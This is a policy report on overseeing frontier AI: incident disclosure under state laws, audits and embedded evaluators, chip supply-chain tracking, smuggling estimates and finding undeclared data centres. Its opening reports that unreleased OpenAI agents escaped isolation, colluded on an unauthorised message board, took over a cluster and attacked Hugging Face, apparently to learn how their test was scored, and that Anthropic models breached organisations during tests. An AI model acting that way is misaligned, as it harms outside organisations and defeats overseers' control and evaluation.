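In July 2026 copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment they were supposed to work in. They took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

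OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Fortune*'s coverage show that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July.

SB 53 was already in force, but it is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attack did any of this. The fourth, which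 requires no physical harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, but it was a test of hacking, and lawyers could argue either way about whether what the agents did to OpenAI's controls counts as deception.

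If the incident qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, their deadlines would have been 23 July. Outsiders cannot easily check what California received, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state's anonymised annual summaries of these reports begin in January 2027. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

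Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that three of its models, including an internal one, had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An unreleased model also gained access to a Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government received a report only in September. Under the three state laws, incident reports go only to state officials unless there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None requires a developer to warn an organisation its model has broken into, or that organisation's government.

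These cases became known because a victim noticed or a developer eventually spoke. They show that developers do disclose embarrassing incidents, sometimes in detail, but not how many incidents remain undisclosed or undetected.

An unreleased model can also affect the outside world through its published output. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company can use, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, so other mathematicians can judge the results, but they cannot test what else the model can do. Publishing a model's output does not make the model available to a third party, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report from OpenAI. On Pistillo's reading, the AI Act might cover the system because readers in the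 EU are using its output.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

Compulsory audits are the remedy that has gone furthest into law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

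The audit mainly checks the company's conduct. If the company's framework requires a certain test before extensive internal use, the auditor can find out whether the company ran it. The law does not require the auditor to test the model independently or to judge whether the framework was strict enough. Because the audit is annual, an agent's escape in January might not appear in an audit report until December.

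Illinois is so far alone in requiring annual audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required them, but only from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped the requirement. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft bill under which the federal government would license organisations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

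An embedded evaluator is an outside expert stationed within the company who can follow a model during development instead of receiving it shortly before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator with access to the logs might have noticed the unauthorised message board before Hugging Face noticed the attack, though OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity and missed it. The arrangement's value would depend on details that a promise leaves open, such as which systems the evaluators can see and whether they may go to the government without the company's permission.

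On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord covers more of the country than the Illinois law and started sooner, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that withdraws risks only embarrassment.

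The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, to report incidents, and to protect employees who speak up. It also proposes giving at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The funding matters because disclosure alone does little if no official has the expertise to understand it.

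### Cost, secrecy and relocation

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest developers, which already publish safety frameworks voluntarily and spend billions of dollars on compute. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard. The Illinois bill passed the state's House 110–0 and its Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Smaller companies would find an annual audit harder to afford. The revenue limit protects them, but it also leaves out rich start-ups with no sales. A limit based on compute spending would close that gap.

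Secrecy is harder to deal with, because every outsider who sees an unreleased model or its training methods could leak them. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on the premises. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from the published audit report. The attorney general's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions, so the auditor may know considerably more than the government that ordered the audit.

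All the laws depend heavily on what the developer chooses to report. The developer counts its own FLOP and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. An outsider can rarely prove the developer wrong, because Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are so rough that a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP could easily look like one trained on half as much. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers.

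The developer also writes its own risk assessments. False statements are illegal, and employees who report them have legal protection, but California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute about every 15 minutes, at the rate Epoch AI reports for the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum is a more serious threat, at $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

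A developer that wants to keep its customers can't avoid regulation by moving abroad. The European Commission applies its rules to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever that company is established. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, even if the developer trained them elsewhere. A company that keeps its model private has more to gain from leaving, because it has no sales to regulate. If it trained and used the model entirely in a country with no such law, the New York and Illinois statutes would not apply, and the AI Act probably would not either. It would still need a country with enough chips and electricity. Renting a data centre in New York or Illinois from abroad would not avoid those states' laws, because both cover models that a company develops even partly in the state.

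## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

A developer that trains and uses its models beyond the reach of these laws still needs chips, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through the same few companies on their way to a data centre. Governments can therefore try to control where the chips go, whatever developers say about their models. The United States has tried to do this with China since 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how well it works.

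### The supply chain

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them. TSMC uses ASML's machines to print circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep up with it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory at scale. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can do this at a comparable scale or yield. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, which cloud companies and developers buy and install.

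| Step | Main companies | What an authority could count | What a government could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Machines, and where each one stands | Export licences for machines, parts and servicing |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | Wafers produced for each designer | Production for a particular buyer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory delivered to each chip designer | Memory exports |
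| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number | Packaging for a particular buyer |
| Design and first sale | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Chips delivered to each customer | Export licences for chips |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell and others | Servers built, and who bought them | Export licences for servers |
| Installation | Cloud companies, developers | Chips present at each site | Power, repairs and software updates |

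The early steps are easier to monitor because so few companies carry them out. Each type of chip uses a known amount of wafer, packaging and memory, so an inspector could also calculate from the suppliers' deliveries how many chips should exist and compare that number with the designers' sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a rough version of this calculation, which uses public information to estimate how much of the three components the leading chip designers consume. A government could demand the companies' own records instead.

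Secret production of frontier AI chips is not yet a serious possibility. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making them would be too large and complex to hide.

Chips become harder to follow once they leave the designer. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the servers may then pass through distributors and smaller cloud companies in several countries. Epoch AI finds that most chips smuggled into China seem to go through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. To find out where a chip ended up, an authority needs records from all of these firms, and a firm diverting chips will falsify its records.

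### How many chips could be missing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that the largest designers had delivered by the end of 2025. (Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, call them chips, but the number of physical chips is different.)

Epoch can match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to named companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 14.3 million, or 71 per cent of the total. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch treats as a single group, and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners.

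If the named companies have the chips that Epoch attributes to them, any hidden project must draw on the remaining 4.5 million, which limits its size. Many of those chips also have identifiable owners. The "other" group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects promoted by governments in Canada, France and elsewhere, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

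A single cluster of a million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days and a run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. The limit therefore does not rule out a secret frontier model, although it does rule out a secret site as large as Colossus 2.

The limit of one million should be treated with caution because it is a judgement about what further tracing would achieve, and the estimates behind it are rough. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are based mainly on company revenues and average prices, and most of those for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. An error of 5 per cent in the total would be as large as the supposed hidden stock. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had overstated the "other" group by about a million H100-equivalents because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips.

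Many chips are also in warehouses or on their way to a customer. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. During those three months, a stolen chip and a chip waiting for its data centre look the same in the sales figures. Epoch leaves out chips Nvidia has made but not yet sold, and chips from smaller designers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which can also train models.

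The figures show who owns the chips but not where they are or what they are used for. Epoch has traced 78 per cent of the world's AI compute to named companies but has located only about 15 per cent of it at particular sites. A government could run a covert project without untraced chips by taking over some that its own companies had bought openly. A Chinese state project could draw on at most all the AI chips in China, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents including Epoch's central estimate of smuggling, while an American one could draw on most of the world's supply.

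All these numbers are out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and a 5 per cent error in it now amounts to two million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to two million H100s. Google had TPUs equivalent to almost four million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

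### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced chips to China, and it normally refused them. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market. The rules have changed often since then, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the lack of a permanent legal framework as one of their weaknesses.

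In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and eligible chips that passed through the country on the way to China incurred a 25 per cent tariff.

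The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China let in few of them because it wanted its companies to use domestic chips. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The United States still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

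The chips in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. It added up the known cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, discounted them for false allegations, and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the quantity each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

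The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Earlier estimates by other analysts were somewhat lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch's. Epoch's estimate is not fully independent of these, because Epoch based much of its dealer model on an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

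In the largest known case, US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China and implies that at least half of the total did. Epoch converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Another case came to light because two counts didn't match. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, although there may be an innocent explanation. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) mentions another case in Singapore, in which the authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth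 $390 million.

Customs records provide a separate check on where chips go. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for ordinary reasons, but seldom by a factor of six.

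Without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought a much larger share of the world's compute. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggled chips made up roughly 3 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, which is too little to close the gap between the two countries' industries.

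The chips smuggled into China are more than enough for one covert project. If all the chips in the Supermicro case had gone to a single site, they could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. Most smuggled chips seem to have gone to many separate customers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. But selling these chips is legal inside China, and a government could buy from many dealers or set up a large smuggling scheme of its own.

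### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips have been able to rent them in other countries, which American rules generally allowed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that analysts have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much it rents, because cloud companies do not publish those figures or, as far as the article can establish, give them to the US government.

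On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule, effective three days later, that requires exporters to get a licence before sending certain chips to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already have such chips may need a licence before they start to supply these customers (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use of the chips directly.

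A cloud company's usage records can expose a covert project only if a government can obtain them and the customer has given its real name. If the new rule leads Chinese companies to smuggle chips they would otherwise have rented, foreign governments will know less about what those companies are doing.

### Chips made in China

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes AI chips called Ascend. In 2025 it overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by its chips' rated speed, mainly because Nvidia's official sales had stopped. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be about 1 per cent if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

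Chinese factories lack the equipment to make advanced chips cheaply in very large numbers. Their chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes the software as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 models most downloaded from its site, found that Z.ai was the only well-known developer to have published documents stating that it trained a model on Ascend chips. Others may train on Ascend chips without disclosing it, as DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is widely reported to do.

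A covert project could still manage with these chips, because it does not have to match Nvidia's output. The venture capital firm Wing VC estimates in *China's Open-Weight Takeover* that shortages of domestic memory limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 of its 910C chips, or similar ones, in 2026. A 910C is somewhat slower than an H100. If that estimate is roughly right, about half of one year's production would be enough for a site that could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month, though the poorer software would add time and engineering work.

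Foreign governments have no records of where Chinese-made chips go after they leave the factory. They can restrict the supply of chipmaking machines and memory, which limits how many chips China makes. They could follow individual chips only if Beijing agreed to let inspectors into the factories.

### Registries and location checks

Export controls apply mainly when a chip is sold. To notice if a chip later goes missing, an authority needs a registry that lists each chip's owner and location. The manufacturer would enter every new chip by its serial number, and owners would report each sale, move or disposal. Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such a registry.

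Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips and rely less on finding secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas many buildings could house a data centre, and a developer may be able to spread one training run over several of them.

Someone must then check that the chips are where the registry lists them. The simplest way is to send inspectors, who count the chips at each site and leave cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart note that this needs no new technology, but the owner must let the inspectors in, as must the host country under an international agreement.

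The alternative is to verify a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent shows that the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Malaysia could pass this test with a server in Singapore. If someone had moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds.

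A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean a bad connection, so several servers have to repeat the test. The greater weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that anyone who extracts the key can put a different device near the server to answer in the chip's place. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. If the owner disconnects a chip, it does not answer at all, and someone has to go and look for it.

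The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows these checks to be made through inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

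The Chip Security Act would help to catch smugglers, but it would not create a complete registry of AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the bill text quoted in the post supports the main criticisms. The Commerce Department would choose the verification method and would need only one. If it chose inspections, they would only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could borrow chips to fill gaps or move incriminating ones away. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill also applies only to chips abroad, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

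None of this was law in early December 2026, but it had become likely. Maggie Eastland reports in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the necessary committee leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bills are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which as introduced would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences; and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Congress dropped a related measure from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

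### Old chips, lost sales and a separate supply chain

Any tracking scheme that begins now would have to cover tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use. Five American companies own about 70 per cent of them, which would make most of them easier to register. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners could also fit some existing chips with a second processor that reports their location. Existing chips left unregistered would make up a smaller share of the total each year. If growth continues at its present rate, chips delivered by the end of 2025 will provide about an eighth of the world's AI compute by spring 2028.

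A project that relies on old chips will fall behind the frontier. But AI chips can stay in service for several years, so governments that want to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability have to find the old chips too.

Industry's main objection is lost sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on overseas data centres could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. That holds only while demand exceeds supply. ASML may have more to lose from the Match Act, since it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Unlike these restrictions, a location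 check lets the sale go ahead, although some foreign buyers may not want a chip that reports to the American government.

The more serious objection is that controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually deprive other governments of their control over its chip supply. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used a version of this argument to win permission for the H200 sales, saying that American companies' absence from China could help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's response somewhat weakens his argument. When the chips were available, it kept most of them out to protect domestic producers, so it evidently wanted its own industry whether or not the United States was willing to sell. Four years of controls may well have strengthened that wish, but nobody can say by how much.

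If Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is right, the controls have so far slowed China's chipmakers more than they have helped them. The forecast assumes that restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory hold. If China learned to make both at scale, outsiders could no longer limit its chip supply. They would also lose much of their ability to estimate it, because Epoch's figures depend on revenues published by companies such as Nvidia.

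## Finding undeclared data centres and projects

Chip records can show a government that chips are missing, but not where they are. Someone then has to search for the undeclared data centre that houses them, or for a person who knows about it. An undeclared data centre is a computing site that its owner was required to report but did not. Analysts who use only public sources have become good at describing large data centres once they have a lead. It is much less certain how well anyone can find one without a lead, or when the owner is trying to hide it.

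### What gives a data centre away

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove before it damages the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that modern AI data centres usually have cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, which looks like large boxes with fans on top. Most also have a row of diesel generators for emergencies and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Many factories have one of these features, so analysts look for all three together.

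Construction is visible too. The sites that Epoch AI follows take between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, and even free satellite images, with ten-metre pixels, show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. For smaller features, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or less. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost more than $140 million. A government could afford that, and may have its own satellites, but a research group has to know roughly where to look.

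Public records often help narrow the search for undeclared data centres. In the United States, a developer needs local permits for construction, water use and air pollution, and many local governments publish them online. The air pollution permit states how many diesel generators a site has and how much power each can supply, which gives a rough idea of the size of the whole site. Grid operators also announce large new customers. Other countries publish less, and Epoch AI may find no permits at all for some sites.

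Epoch's search in Madison County, Mississippi, combined several of these sources. The *New York Times* had reported that Amazon had data centres in the area. Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers have also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

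To estimate a site's power, Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. The true capacity can be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts, though where other estimates were available, Epoch's were between 77 and 118 per cent of them. Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

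### How much searchers have located

Epoch AI began its public survey in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then, a share it gives as about 15 per cent. This is the share that Epoch had found, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch to the same effect. It is sometimes mistaken for the share that Epoch had not seen. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15 per cent to a later estimate of the world total, 20.2 million, but 2.5 million is only about 12 per cent of that total.

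The survey has since grown quickly, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 30 and 79 per cent. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents in service, a 46 per cent share leaves more than 20 million that Epoch has not located.

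Few of those 20 million are likely to be hidden. Epoch generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, concentrates on the largest ones, and covers the United States more thoroughly than other countries. It has also traced most of the world's chips to named companies, even where it doesn't know which building they are in. But its success with large sites is a poor guide to its chances of finding a small one. One edition of Epoch AI's survey lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about a twentieth of that average.

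Nearly all of these discoveries also began with an announcement, a news story, a social media post or an existing database. Epoch acknowledges that it will miss sites too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some large data centres are also hard to recognise. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

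The FAS study examined two sites whose locations were already public. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, a photograph taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although FAS says the company had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

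Satellite images can therefore expose a company's false statements about a site it has declared. FAS considers them poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the main buildings may look too ordinary and recent high-resolution images are expensive. (The study's author also worked on Epoch's survey, so the two are not fully independent.) Thermal images might help. In March 2026 SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat at 3.5-metre resolution, and FAS suggests testing such images on working data centres.

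### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a searcher would see at different scales. The power figures in the table assume H100 chips. The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed many, especially in China.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Sites that look or consume alike |
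|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or long rows of chillers | No separate count; some cryptocurrency mines are larger |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus mines, factories and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses |

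A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is a major industrial installation. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a slightly smaller one in Virginia, with 88,000 H100-equivalents, 82 MW of computing hardware and a cost of $3.1 billion. Epoch could tell that one of the site's buildings was running because the spinning fans left coloured smears in the satellite image.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is far smaller but still stands out, because a group of cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. The site fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

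Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents normally uses air-cooled chillers instead, which look from above like those on a hospital or a mid-sized office. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, and the units that cool it resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, so satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

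Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Unlike most shops and offices, a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, which average about 75 MW each. Investigators could check every customer with a steady load of 10 MW, since there are probably thousands at most, but not every customer with a steady load of 100 kW. They also need the electricity company to hand over its records, which a hostile government would forbid, whereas they can use satellite images without anyone's permission. Combining the two helps where both are available, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power.

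The 10 MW figure for the limit of satellite detection comes largely from one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They do not say how many sites the sample contained.

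Four misses are too few to establish much, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also contained no data centre between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real detection limit could be anywhere in that range, or somewhat above it if few of the detected sites were close to 10 MW. The general pattern is better supported than the exact limit, because it agrees with what is known about cooling equipment.

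Clymer's result is compatible with FAS's view that satellite images are a poor way to find unknown sites, because recognising a data centre in a picture of one is much easier than searching a country for it. If a program mistook one ordinary building in a thousand for a data centre, a search of a million ordinary buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's program. They recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming suspected sites with other evidence.

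More efficient chips will make undeclared data centres harder to find even if detection methods stay the same, because satellites and electricity records reveal a site's power use rather than its computing capacity. A site with newer chips can match the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s while drawing less than 10 MW.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All these limits assume that the owner does not try to avoid attention. If the owner tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding one of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at finding one of 10,000. They therefore cannot rule out hidden sites between those sizes, although they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

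This range is a judgement about what each method can detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment needs more research. The real limit also depends on what intelligence agencies can find by combining their methods, which is mostly secret. Even a government that knows its own agencies' methods may overestimate them, since it will seldom learn of the sites it missed.

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on the rule being enforced. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years for a run of that size, and the result would be badly out of date by then. A site with 100,000 would need almost ten months. The proposed superintelligence treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could finish in three days and 1,000 in a month. The treaty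 would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, but satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger.

Searching for buildings could not be enough to enforce that treaty. Its supporters would also have to account for the chips before anyone hid them, or learn about a project from the people involved. Dividing a training run among several small sites would make the search even harder.

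### People who know about a project

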